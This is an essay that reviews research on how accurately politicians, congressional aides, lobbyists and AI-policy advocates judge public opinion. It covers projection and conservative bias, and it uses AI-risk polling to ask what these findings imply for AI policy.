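# How accurately advocates and policymakers perceive public opinion on AI risk

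## What it means to judge public opinion accurately

Advocates and policymakers often make claims about what the public thinks of artificial intelligence (AI). A senator might report that constituents fear for their jobs, or a campaigner might tell a committee that voters want dangerous systems banned, or that hardly anyone cares. These claims express second-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about what other people believe or want. Advocates are people who campaign to change AI policy, whether toward more regulation or less. Policymakers are elected politicians, their staff, and the officials who shape law or rules. Both groups often base their impressions of public opinion on conversations, letters and headlines. Polls offer a check on those impressions, and there are many more polls about AI than there were in 2022, most of them American and some British.

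A lawmaker who says that "people are worried about AI taking jobs" could mean several things, and a poll can help check the claim only once it is clear which one is meant. The lawmaker may mean that worried people outnumber the rest, which is a claim about direction, or that a rough share of people are worried, such as "nearly everyone", which is a claim about level. The remark may also be about importance (pollsters also call this salience), meaning how much the worry matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Or it may mean that people fear job loss more than other effects of AI, such as fraud or extinction.

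A person can know how many people hold a view and still misjudge how much it matters to them. Suppose 70% of voters tell a pollster they worry about AI and jobs, but only 2% name AI as the country's biggest problem. A lawmaker who guesses 70% and then expects the worry to decide the next election has overestimated its importance. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy because of a similar puzzle, which is that many people expect AI to transform labor markets, yet it has not become a strongly polarizing political issue.

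A lawmaker also has to specify whose opinion they are estimating. The polling firm Verasight found in 2026 that confirmed American voters, especially primary voters, were more skeptical of AI and more supportive of oversight than non-voters. A lawmaker could describe the views of all adults correctly and still underestimate voters' skepticism and support for oversight.

### Putting a number on the mistake

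The perception error is the gap, in percentage points, between someone's estimate of public support and the support a poll measures. If the poll puts support at $p$ and person $i$ guesses $g_i$, the error is $g_i - p$, which is positive when the guess is too high. Two averages describe a group of $n$ people:

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i - p| \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - p)$$

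The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, whatever their direction. Bias is the average with the signs kept, so it shows whether the group guesses too high or too low overall. If 60% of the public supports a rule on AI and three lawmakers guess 40%, 55% and 75%, their mean absolute error is about 13 percentage points, and their bias is about 3 points too low.

| Guess | Error | Absolute error | Majority on the right side? |
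|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −20 | 20 | No |
| 55% | −5 | 5 | Yes |
| 75% | +15 | 15 | Yes |
| Average | −3.3 (bias) | 13.3 | One of three wrong |

Two of these lawmakers are far off, but their errors nearly cancel, so the bias alone makes the group look rather accurate. A guess can also be close to the true level of support and still be wrong about whether a majority is in favor. If true support were 52%, a guess of 48% would be only four points off but would wrongly put support below half. A guess of 95% would correctly identify a majority, despite being 43 points too high.

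Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, in *Inaccurate Politicians*, used both kinds of measure on politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. They asked each politician to imagine putting a policy proposal to a representative sample of citizens, then to estimate what share would be undecided and what share of those with an opinion would agree. Excluding undecided people can change the correct answer substantially. If 45% of people support a proposal, 30% oppose it and 25% have no view, support is 45% of everybody but 60% of those with an opinion. A politician who answers "45%" is exactly right if the question is about everybody, but 15 points too low if it is about only those with an opinion.

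An average miss of 13 points is hard to judge on its own because some error is unavoidable, so Walgrave and colleagues compared politicians with chance and with ordinary citizens doing the same task. Someone who picks a number between 0 and 100 at random will miss by 25 points on average when the public splits evenly, and by 41 when 90% are in favor. (The general formula, with $p$ as the percentage in favor, is $(p^2 + (100-p)^2)/200$. It gives 26 points for the 60% example, so the three lawmakers' error is half that of a random guesser.) Ordinary citizens are the more demanding comparison, because politicians' careers depend on their sense of the voters and most citizens have nothing at stake. The politicians' estimates were only a few points more accurate than the citizens'.

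### Two routes from opinion to policy

Misjudging public opinion does harm when somebody acts on the mistake. In 1963 the political scientists Warren Miller and Donald Stokes described two ways for public opinion to shape policy, which Walgrave and colleagues take as their starting point. In the first, voters elect politicians who share their preferences, and those politicians produce policy that matches opinion by following their own convictions, without having to guess what voters want. In the second, politicians do what they think voters want, so policy can match opinion only as well as they perceive it. The second route probably matters a good deal for AI, a subject so new that few sitting politicians can have won office for their views on it.

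Miller and Stokes found that perceptions of public opinion affected how members of the US Congress voted, and later researchers found similar effects among French deputies and state legislators in New Mexico. Politicians can also lead opinion, in which case policy matches opinion without the public having influenced it. Even a politician who intends to vote against public opinion benefits from judging it accurately, since an unpopular vote needs a good explanation.

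Advocates also have a practical reason to judge public opinion accurately. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* argues that neglecting the public's views "may be a strategic error" for technologists and policymakers, whatever their goals. The same applies to advocates, since a group that misjudges which AI risk people fear most may spend its money on a message that few people respond to.

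### Projection and pluralistic ignorance

Psychologists distinguish two ways people misjudge what others think. False consensus, or projection, means overestimating how many people share one's own view. Pluralistic ignorance means that most members of a group hold a view but wrongly think most others do not. (Some researchers use the second term for any shared misjudgment of what others think.) *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), a review of the research, recounts an early example that Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport published in 1931. Most White members of American college fraternities said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but most also voted consistently to keep them out, because those in favor of admitting them believed they were outnumbered.

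Projection and pluralistic ignorance have opposite effects on someone in the majority. If 60% of the public supports the rule, projection leads a lawmaker who also supports it to guess above 60%, while pluralistic ignorance leads the same lawmaker to guess below 50%. Both lead a lawmaker who opposes the rule to guess too low.

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance can occur together because they are different statistics. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* defines false consensus as a correlation between people's own views and their estimates of others' views, and pluralistic ignorance as a gap between a group's real average and the average its members perceive. Suppose 60% of a group support a rule, and supporters guess on average that 45% support it, while opponents guess 35%. The ten-point difference is a sign of projection. Yet the average guess is 41%, 19 points too low, and the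 typical supporter thinks supporters are a minority. Because supporters underestimate their own side, their projection shows up only when their guesses are compared with the opponents'.

Fornaro (2025), in *Conservative bias in perceptions of public opinion among citizens*, found this combination in a survey of 1,536 Americans about abortion. Respondents gave their own view and guessed the average American's on a scale coded from −3 (strongly oppose) to 3 (strongly support). On access to abortion for an unmarried woman, real opinion averaged 0.11 and perceived opinion −0.07. The gap is small, but it made slight support look like slight opposition. People who called themselves "pro-life" accounted for most of the underestimation, which suggests that they projected their own views onto others. Respondents on both sides also knew that their own views were more extreme than average, so this knowledge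 evidently does not prevent projection.

Studies of climate opinion have found much larger gaps. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, surveyed 6,119 Americans and found that 80–90% underestimated public support for major climate policies. The pattern is nearly worldwide. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, draw on a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to address climate change, but people thought only 43% were. Estimates were higher in countries where more people were willing. The paper attributes this to projection combined with a downward bias, though people may simply have noticed how willing others in their country were.

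People infer a large group's general view from the members they can observe, who are seldom typical. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* cites a 1972 study of Vassar, a college with a liberal reputation, where students overestimated how liberal their peers were. Its author attributed this to a conspicuous minority of very liberal students and faculty. Mainstream and social media also overrepresent extreme positions. The letters lawmakers receive can be similarly unrepresentative. Fornaro notes earlier findings that conservative Americans contact their representatives more than liberals do, so a politician who counts letters will tend to think the district is more conservative than it is. These findings don't establish the direction of error on AI. An advocate who fears extinction and works among people who share that fear might overestimate public concern, while a legislator who hears mostly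 from companies might underestimate it.

### What a poll question can show

A perception error is the gap between someone's guess about public opinion and a poll result, so it depends on the poll's wording as much as on the guess. A prompted question names a risk and asks for a reaction, an open question lets people answer in their own words, and a ranking question makes them choose among several items.

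Prompted questions about AI can produce very high numbers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 86% of the 1,001 people in a YouGov poll believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. This is good evidence that most people accept the possibility when asked about it, but it does not show whether they had thought about it before or how it compares with their other worries. Open questions come closer to measuring what is on people's minds, but they miss worries that people do not recall at the time. Rankings show the order of people's worries but not their strength, since someone who is barely worried about anything still has to rank something first.

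Agreement bias can also distort poll results, because some respondents agree with whatever statement they read. The seven-country study *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people "to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7. With a question in this form, researchers cannot separate people who want regulation from people who tend to agree with any statement. Pollsters can reduce the problem by giving half the sample the opposite statement, or by making respondents choose between two positions.

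Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* argues that respondents to two American polls from 2025 had different things in mind when they read "AI". Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and the public split almost evenly. Pew asked whether people felt more concerned or more excited, and the concerned outnumbered the excited by five to one. Respondents may well have understood "AI" differently, but the questions also asked for different judgments, one about benefits and drawbacks and the other about feelings, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the word.

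Some pollsters define AI before asking questions about it. A 2025 questionnaire by the Program for Public Consultation mentioned ChatGPT and similar programs, realistic fake images and video, and uses in fields from healthcare to criminal justice. Such definitions give respondents roughly the same thing in mind, but also leave them knowing more about AI than the general public. The results are therefore a poorer test of a lawmaker's guess about what people think now.

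*What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the most useful guide to these problems. It includes an example of how one poll can support several headlines. In a British government survey, 28% of adults said AI had more risks than benefits, 14% said the opposite, and the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal. A headline could say that only 28% are pessimists, or that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one.

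Dreksler and colleagues also had access to a database of survey questions that researchers asked between 2014 and 2023. Of 112 studies with information on sampling, only 18% used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. About 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe about AI, while 4% were about emotions and 7% about behavior, so importance is much harder to check than direction or level. The review does include one piece of evidence that vague terms don't always distort answers. When researchers asked Americans in 2018 which applications used "AI", "robots" or both, the choice of term made little difference.

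### The missing study, and what stands in for it

A simple, direct test would be to ask a few hundred legislators and campaigners what share of the public fears a given AI risk, survey the public about the same risk, and subtract one figure from the other. No published study appears to have done this with advocates, lawmakers, their staff or ordinary citizens. In January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues noted that climate researchers track both actual and perceived support for action, and they suggested similar work on AI. Private polling may exist, since political pollsters generally keep their results to themselves. The most closely related published study, *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, compares what people expect of themselves and of others with AI tools that modify or write messages, but it covers behavior rather than risk.

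The remaining evidence is indirect, and the most common kind concerns elites' own views. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly saw technology as a complement to workers, while citizens were more likely to see it as a replacement. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023*, 44% of British members of parliament felt optimistic about AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) describes a survey of American congressional aides' opinions in *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*. But a mayor who thinks that AI helps workers may still know that the town disagrees, so a difference in views is not in itself a misperception. Such data bear on accuracy only if elites project their own views onto the public, and nobody has measured how much they do so on AI. The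 word "gaps" in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) can mislead, because it refers to differences between what experts and the public think of AI and involves no guesses about what anyone else thinks.

Stated impressions come closer to second-order beliefs, but they are rarely precise enough to score. In a 2025 podcast hosted by Robert Wiblin, a speaker who works on AI said "we're just completely out of touch" with how the general public feels. The speaker then described the public's worries about disempowerment and damaged relationships, but said these would not top the speaker's own list. The speaker therefore seems to know the public's priorities but not share them. *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians*, by the campaign group Center for AI Policy, likewise argues that the public is ahead of its representatives on AI safety, and cites a survey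 in which Americans were wary of trusting AI. But people can be wary of AI without demanding legislation, and slow lawmakers may know what voters want and have other reasons to wait.

Campaigners' choice of message may also indicate how they perceive public opinion. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication built around extinction has not produced sustained public mobilization. If campaigners led with extinction because they expected it to mobilize people, they misjudged how important the issue is to the public. But they may have led with it because they believe the risk is real, or because they were addressing officials and scientists.

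Researchers have both politicians' guesses about public opinion and polls to compare them with only on issues other than AI. The results are hard to apply to AI because Walgrave and colleagues deliberately chose policies that were prominent and not technical. Much of AI policy is technical, and politicians have had only a few years to hear from voters about it, so their errors on AI could easily be larger.

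## How well politicians, staff and lobbyists judge opinion on other issues

Politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany misjudge public support for a policy by an average of 17.6 percentage points. Walgrave and colleagues got this figure by comparing politicians' estimates with surveys of at least 1,000 citizens in each country. They interviewed 866 national and regional politicians, and an interviewer stayed in the room while each one answered on a computer, so that no aide could do it instead. The politicians made more than 10,000 estimates, some about the general public and some about people who vote for their own party. (The 368 Swiss politicians did not estimate the general public's opinion, so the figures for the general public come from 488 politicians in the other three countries.)

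Random guesses about the same proposals would have missed by 29 to 32 points, depending on the country, while 6,653 ordinary citizens missed by 20.9. Citizens were therefore around ten points more accurate than chance, and politicians were only three points more accurate than citizens.

Politicians were also wrong about which side had the majority on an average of 2.3 out of eight proposals, or 29% of the time. Citizens were wrong on 2.7, and random guessing would average four. Close divisions in opinion explain few of these mistakes, since 70% of them concerned proposals on which at least 60% of people with an opinion took the same side. Fewer than one politician in ten got all eight right, and about one in five did no better than chance. Politicians misjudged the level of support by an average of 11 points when they identified the majority correctly and 33 points when they didn't, so the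 overall average of 17.6 describes neither case well.

A politician who is right about the majority on almost six proposals out of eight could still usually do what most people want by following those perceptions. Politicians may also check polls before an important vote, whereas in the interviews they spent about half a minute on each proposal (in the countries where the software kept time). Walgrave and colleagues reply that they chose prominent issues, on which politicians had probably seen plenty of evidence. They add that politicians also give interviews, argue within their parties and talk to voters, often on issues with no reliable polls. This is a good reply for most of a politician's work, but it doesn't show how well informed politicians are just before they vote.

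Politicians' estimates of opinion among their own party's voters were off by about 20 points, two or three points more than their estimates for the whole public, even though many say they care more about their supporters. They identified the majority view slightly more often among their own voters, probably because a party's voters agree with one another more than the public does. The larger errors suggest that politicians overestimate this agreement. Politicians who judged the public well also tended to judge their party's voters well, so they don't seem to specialize in one audience.

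Only 15% of the German politicians and 17% of the Canadians agreed to take part, so these samples may not be representative. But about three quarters of the Belgians took part, and their errors were still large. For comparison, Walgrave's team cites a study by Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter in which American legislators misjudged opinion in their own districts by about 18 points.

### Overestimating conservatism

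In the United States, politicians' guesses about public opinion have mostly been too conservative. *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018) found that state politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were. The study used 3,765 surveys collected from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014, on nine issues. About 21% of the politicians invited to the main survey, in October 2014, responded.

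Broockman and Skovron asked politicians what percentage of people in their district would agree with a policy statement. They copied the 2014 statements almost word for word from a poll of 56,200 Americans and matched the people in that poll to state legislative districts by ZIP code and race. This let them compare the politicians' average guess with average opinion in the same districts. They also estimated opinion in each district from its demographic makeup and got very similar results.

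The table gives real support and the average guess as percentages, and errors in percentage points. A minus sign means the politicians guessed too low.

| Policy | Real support | Average guess | Democrats' error | Republicans' error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 | −32 | −42 |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 | −13 | −26 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 | −2 | −15 |
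| Universal healthcare (2012) | 57 | 43 | −7 | −21 |
| Abortion always legal | 55 | 46 | −6 | −15 |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | 46 | 37 | −6 | −13 |
| Religious exemptions from covering birth control | 44 | 47 | −3 | +13 |
| Police questioning of suspected undocumented immigrants | 38 | 50 | +8 | +18 |
| Abolishing federal welfare programs (2012) | 9 | 32 | +16 | +30 |

Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. In districts evenly split on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician thought opponents outnumbered supporters by nearly three to one. But Democrats also overestimated how conservative their districts were on every policy except birth control, so wishful thinking cannot fully explain the errors.

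Broockman and Skovron checked whether the poll, rather than the politicians, was wrong. In the few districts where both the Democratic and the Republican candidate responded, the Republican still tended to describe a more conservative electorate than the Democrat did, and when they disagreed about the same voters, the two candidates could not both be right. The overall results also changed little when the researchers counted only people who had voted in 2014, or only politicians who won.

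Part of the conservative lean in these guesses may come from uncertainty rather than ideology. Someone unsure of a percentage may well guess near 50%, and on eight of these nine policies a guess of 50% would have overestimated conservatism. This could account for nearly all of the error on background checks. It doesn't explain why the average guess for a ban on assault rifles was 39%, well below 50%, or why politicians guessed 37% for legal status, further from 50% than the true 46%.

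The lean may also be recent. Broockman and Skovron did not find it in data on politicians' perceptions from 1958, 1992 and 2000, though they warn that these older studies have serious limitations. They do not expect it to be permanent, and suggest that events such as protests against Donald Trump's presidency could shift politicians' perceptions the other way.

*Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative* (Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues, 2023) tests whether politicians elsewhere also overestimate voters' conservatism. It uses the same 866 interviews in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland as Walgrave's paper, so the two are not independent evidence. On average across all the proposals they judged, 81% of the politicians overestimated voters' conservatism. The share ranged from 64% in Wallonia, the French-speaking part of Belgium, to 92% in Canada.

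Politicians' tendency to overestimate how conservative the public is was strongest on pensions. On immigration, it held in Belgium and Switzerland, but Canadian and German politicians thought the public was more liberal than it was. Unlike in the United States, politicians on the right did not consistently make larger errors than those on the left. The tendency is common but has clear exceptions, so predicting the direction of error on a new issue requires knowing what causes it.

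### Congressional staff

Members of Congress rely on senior aides to tell them what constituents want. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 of these aides in August 2016, mostly chiefs of staff and legislative directors. Only 9.6% of invited aides took part, and 54% of respondents worked in Democratic offices, which employ 43% of senior staff. Over 80% of the aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to the advice they gave.

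The aides estimated support in their own district or state for five policies that Congress had recently considered. Their guesses ranged from 0% to 100%, but actual support varied much less. Support for limiting carbon dioxide emissions, for example, was between 50% and 82% in every district. 78% of aides underestimated it, and 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

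Aides with long careers in Congress were no more accurate than newcomers, and aides whose bosses faced a tight race were generally no more accurate than those whose bosses held safe seats. On background checks, Republican aides in competitive seats did better than those in safe ones, but even aides who expected a two-point victory were off by about 43 points.

Contact with interest groups did predict how accurately aides judged public opinion. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides how much they relied on various organizations when considering legislation. These included business and conservative groups, such as the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Rifle Association, and liberal groups with a mass membership, such as the Sierra Club and the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups were less accurate, as were aides whose bosses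 got a larger share of their campaign money from industries with a stake in the policy.

This does not show that liberal groups are better informed about the public, because on four of the five policies most people in almost every district took the liberal side. An aide who listened only to liberal groups would therefore have looked well informed. A fairer test would include several issues on which the public is conservative. The researchers also could not separate the influence of business from that of ideology, because nearly all the business groups in the survey took conservative positions.

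An experiment in the same survey avoids some of these problems. The researchers asked aides to imagine that 2, 20 or 200 letters had arrived about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of aides considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when the writers were simply constituents and 29% when they were members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Over a third of aides called the citizens' group letters "not at all representative". These differences are large, but each version went to only 17 to 36 aides and the researchers had not registered their hypotheses in advance, so the results need replication before anyone relies on them.

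Campaign donors may also influence what aides think. To measure this without asking aides directly, the researchers showed them a list of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy and asked only how many had. Half of the aides saw a list with one extra item, a group that had donated to their boss. These aides reported 0.45 more items on average than the others, which implies that about 45% of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor. The standard error is 27 points, so the true share could be far smaller or larger. The result also concerns aides' own policy views, so it is relevant to how they perceive public opinion only if they project those views onto constituents.

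### Lobbyists, officials and media figures

Most advocates hold no office and do not work for a legislator, so the closest evidence about them comes from research on other unelected elites. One such study is *The People Think What I Think* (2024), by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira. Its participants ranged from government officials to lobbyists and media figures, according to *Elites Misperceive the Public*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Furnas. All of these groups thought public opinion was closer to their own opinions than it was.

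People who strongly supported a policy overestimated public support for it by about ten points, and people who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount. If 60% of the public supports a policy, a lobbyist who strongly favors it will, on average, put support at about 70%, and one who strongly opposes it will put support at about 50%. The opponent will therefore think the public is evenly split when a majority supports the policy.

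The same error matters more when the public is closer to evenly divided. If real support were 55%, strong opponents would guess 45% and wrongly believe that most people agreed with them. Strong supporters would make the corresponding mistake if real support were 45%. An error of this size leads one side to mistakenly think it has the majority whenever real support is between 40% and 60%.

If a group has equal numbers of strong supporters and strong opponents of a policy, their errors in estimating public support cancel out. But people in a campaign group tend to want the same policy, so they all tend to overestimate public support for it, and colleagues who compare impressions will find that they agree.

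Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024) checked these results in *A comment on "The people think what I think"*. They reran the original analysis code and got the same main findings. They then replaced the measure of public opinion with one from another nationally representative survey conducted at the same time, and tried different statistical models. The findings were largely robust to both changes, and the original pattern also held across professions, parties and levels of trust in partisan news. Because the checks reused the original answers from elites, they cannot show whether a different sample of lobbyists and officials would make the same errors.

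Society Today's *Egocentrism in Politics*, which appears to summarize the same study, gives an average error of 13.7 points. The figure for politicians is higher, at 17.6 points, but the two groups judged different policies in different countries, so the comparison does not show that lobbyists know the public better than politicians do. The summary also reports errors in both ideological directions, with Republican elites underestimating support for a wealth tax and Democratic elites overestimating support for a path to citizenship. Among unelected elites, a person's own opinion seems to predict the direction of error better than a general tendency to overestimate the public's conservatism does.

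### Projection as an explanation

Projection would explain why lobbyists on opposite sides err in opposite directions. It is also a decent way to estimate public opinion for someone whose own opinions are common. *Projection in Politicians' Perceptions of Public Opinion* (Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary politician who estimates majority opinion on 100 policies and agrees with most voters on 75 of them. The politician assumes that most voters agree with them on 80 of the policies and disagree on the other 20, but has no skill at telling which are which.

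| | Assumes voters agree | Assumes voters disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Voters do agree (75) | 60 right | 15 wrong |
| Voters do not agree (25) | 20 wrong | 5 right |
| Share wrong | 25% | 75% |

This politician judges public opinion correctly on 65 issues out of 100. A politician with the same views who always assumed the public agreed would be right on 75, because those views are usually popular. Projection reduces accuracy on the 25 issues where the politician and the public differ, making the politician wrong on 20 of them.

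In an experiment that Sevenans and colleagues discuss, Miguel Pereira warned politicians about projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. The politicians projected less, but their estimates of public opinion became no more accurate, apparently because they also stopped projecting when voters did share their views. Warning advocates about projection may therefore do little good unless they also get better information.

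Sevenans and colleagues found that the same 866 politicians in Europe and Canada projected their own opinions onto the public. They did this more when estimating the opinions of their party's voters than those of the general public or their district. The researchers had expected elected politicians to project less than ordinary citizens, since politicians have staff and good reasons to be accurate. In three of the four countries, politicians were no better than citizens at avoiding mistaken projection.

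Projection still cannot explain the American results by itself. If it were the only cause, Democratic politicians would think the public too liberal and Republicans would think it too conservative. The errors in Broockman and Skovron's data have a part that both parties share and a part that separates them. If $e_D$ and $e_R$ are the two parties' errors on a policy, these parts are

$$\text{shared} = \frac{e_D + e_R}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{party} = \frac{|e_R - e_D|}{2}$$

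Across all nine policies, the shared part of the error ranges from 5 points on religious exemptions from covering birth control, where the party part is 8, to about 37 on background checks, where the party part is about 5. The party part stays between roughly 4 and 8 points throughout. Party is only a rough stand-in for a politician's own view, and Democrats and Republicans also hear from different people. Still, projection seems to add a fairly steady, modest error, and something else seems to produce the very large ones.

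The same pattern was stronger among congressional aides. Depending on the policy, guesses of public support by aides who favored it and aides who opposed it were 17 to 36 points apart. But on every policy except Obamacare repeal, both groups underestimated public support on average.

### Skewed contact and election results

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians share this error because of who contacts them. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House of Representatives, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. In districts with a Republican member, 43% of Republican citizens and 30% of Democrats had been in touch, compared with 36% and 33% in districts with a Democratic member. The timing also fits this explanation, because surveys from 1980 to 1992 show no such difference between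 the parties, and the older data on politicians' perceptions don't show that error.

Differences in who contacts politicians explain the size of these errors less well. Republicans made up 36% of citizens and 40% of those who got in touch in districts with Democratic members, compared with 50% and 62% in Republican districts. If every Republican opposed a policy and everyone else supported it, a politician who judged opinion only by the people who got in touch would be off by 4 points in the Democratic districts and 12 in the Republican ones. Real issues divide the parties less cleanly, so the error should be smaller. Yet on a ban on assault rifles, Democratic state politicians were off by 13 points and Republicans by 26.

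A disproportionate number of letters from Republicans therefore cannot produce errors this large. The Republicans who write may also be more conservative than other Republicans, which would add to the error. Data on gun policy offer some support for this. Among gun owners in the National Rifle Association, 46% said they had contacted an official about gun policy, compared with 21% of all gun owners and 12% of people without guns. Broockman and Skovron treat contact as a sign of wider activity, such as attending town hall meetings, and call their evidence on causes tentative.

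Evidence from abroad gives less support to the idea that politicians overestimate conservatism because conservatives contact them more. Pilet and colleagues asked citizens for their position on each policy and whether they had contacted a politician in the past year, which is a more direct test than comparing the supporters of two parties. Conservatives were not consistently more active than liberals, except on pensions. Pensions were also the issue on which politicians overestimated conservatism most, so contact may matter there. They suggest several other possible sources of the error, including business lobbying and conservative messages that are more memorable without being more numerous, but did not test them.

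Politicians can also infer opinion from elections by assuming that people who voted for a party broadly agree with it, which is sensible when nothing better is available. But Walgrave's team found that politicians estimated percentages less accurately for their own party's voters than for the general public. If the inference worked well, they would have been more accurate about their own voters. This suggests that politicians can learn too little from a vote about what a person thinks of any one policy.

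Election results may nevertheless explain why the American politicians judged differences between districts better than they judged levels of support. Politicians in more liberal districts guessed higher support for liberal policies, and their guesses were strongly related to real opinion, but the guesses were too conservative almost everywhere. Past votes show which districts are more liberal than others, but not whether 50% or 85% of people in a district want background checks, so politicians who relied on them would make this kind of error.

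Polls would supply the missing number, but most of the state politicians reported taking none. Those who took more polls were not significantly more accurate, perhaps because campaigns seldom ask about individual policies. (Experiments that gave legislators polling data on a specific policy did change some of their votes.)

### Knowing which issues matter to voters

All of these studies measured whether politicians and other elites know how many people support a policy, not whether they know how much people care about it. Walgrave and colleagues consider this a gap in their own work, because a politician who misjudges how much voters care may neglect an issue voters consider urgent or spend years on one they barely notice. They cite Philip Converse and Roy Pierce's 1986 study of representation in France as a precedent and call for more research.

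There is better evidence about how politicians judge how important an issue is. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 of the congressional aides in 2017. Offices generally log every call, letter, e-mail and fax in a database, which shows how many people have contacted the office about each issue and on which side. At weekly meetings with the member, aides review the issues they have heard about most, which helps the office decide what to work on.

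A log like this counts messages accurately, but the count mixes together how many people care, how strongly they care and how well somebody has organized them. Two hundred letters may come from two hundred worried people who had never written before, or from one group's mailing list. An issue that worries many people slightly will hardly show up. Aides evidently know some of this, since they gave little weight to letters from a citizens' group in the experiment. But an aide can know that the mail is unrepresentative and still not know what a representative sample of people would say.

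Research by Adam Thal, which Niskanen Center covers in the same podcast episode, found that politicians overestimate how many financial struggles their constituents face, contrary to the common idea that politicians are too comfortable to notice hardship. This suggests that they could also overestimate how much an economic threat weighs on voters, though they may believe that people are struggling without believing that those people rank the economy first. Correcting the politicians' misperceptions did not change their opinions.

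### What would carry over to AI

Projection is the finding most likely to hold for AI, because it does not depend on parties having taken sides. People who work full-time for or against AI regulation presumably have strong views, and the ten-point error among unelected elites is a reasonable first guess for them. Many legislators probably have no strong view of AI policy, so they have less to project. Projection makes either group less accurate when their views differ from the public's, but an advocate who happens to share the majority's view will appear to judge opinion well without having learned anything about it.

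Election results should be a worse guide to opinion on AI than to opinion on guns or abortion. A state legislator who knows that a district votes Democratic can infer that support for gun control is higher there than in a Republican district. Where the parties have no settled positions on AI, the legislator can infer little from the same vote about the district's views on it. Legislators might then be unable to tell even which districts support a rule more, which is the part of judging opinion that American politicians did well on older issues.

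The tendency to overestimate conservatism is harder to apply to AI, because it is often unclear which side of an AI question is conservative. Its possible causes also imply different errors. If politicians hear too much from conservative citizens, their errors on AI should depend on what those citizens think of it. If they hear too much from business, they should underestimate support for rules that AI companies oppose, and letters from a large AI company's employees might have more influence in a congressional office than letters from a safety campaign. If politicians guess near the middle when unsure, they should underestimate the size of any large majority, whether it wants more regulation or less.

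Researchers could distinguish some of these causes by surveying legislators about public support for an AI rule that companies oppose and on which the public is almost evenly divided. Legislators who guess near the middle would be nearly right, while those who judge public opinion by what company lobbyists tell them would still underestimate support.

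## How worried people are about AI, and how much it affects their votes

The day before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the commentator Steve Everley joked on X that headlines, but not voters, were calling it the data center election. (Data centers are the warehouses of computers that AI runs on.) That same day, campaign operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* that messages against data centers were doing badly with voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (Britschgi, 2026) cites both, but concludes that an "anti-data center electorate" punished Donald Trump and the Republicans. A day later, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) described the results as voters fighting back against tech oligarchs.

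These are recent versions of two opposite impressions. One is that ordinary people hardly think about AI or simply enjoy using it, and the other is that the public is in revolt against it. It is hard to find a named politician or AI executive who has stated either so plainly, though Wiblin suggested in September 2025 that a public debate about AI could surprise company leaders. Neither impression includes a percentage, but polls can still show, at least in the United States, whether each was right about the direction, level and importance of public concern.

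### The jump in 2023

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organization, has used the same question to ask adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series in percentages.

| Year | More excited | More concerned | Concerned minus excited | Equally both |
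|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 37 | 19 | 45 |
| 2022 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 46 |
| 2023 | 10 | 52 | 42 | 36 |
| 2024 | 11 | 51 | 40 | 38 |
| 2025 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 38 |
| 2026 | 9 | 52 | 43 | 37 |

In 2021, people concerned about AI already outnumbered those excited about it by two to one, though the largest group had mixed feelings. Anyone who thought the public was mostly enthusiastic was wrong even then. Concern rose by 14 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and other chatbots spread, and has hardly changed since. Pew's samples are large (about 5,000 adults in 2025), but differences of a point or two could still be due to chance.

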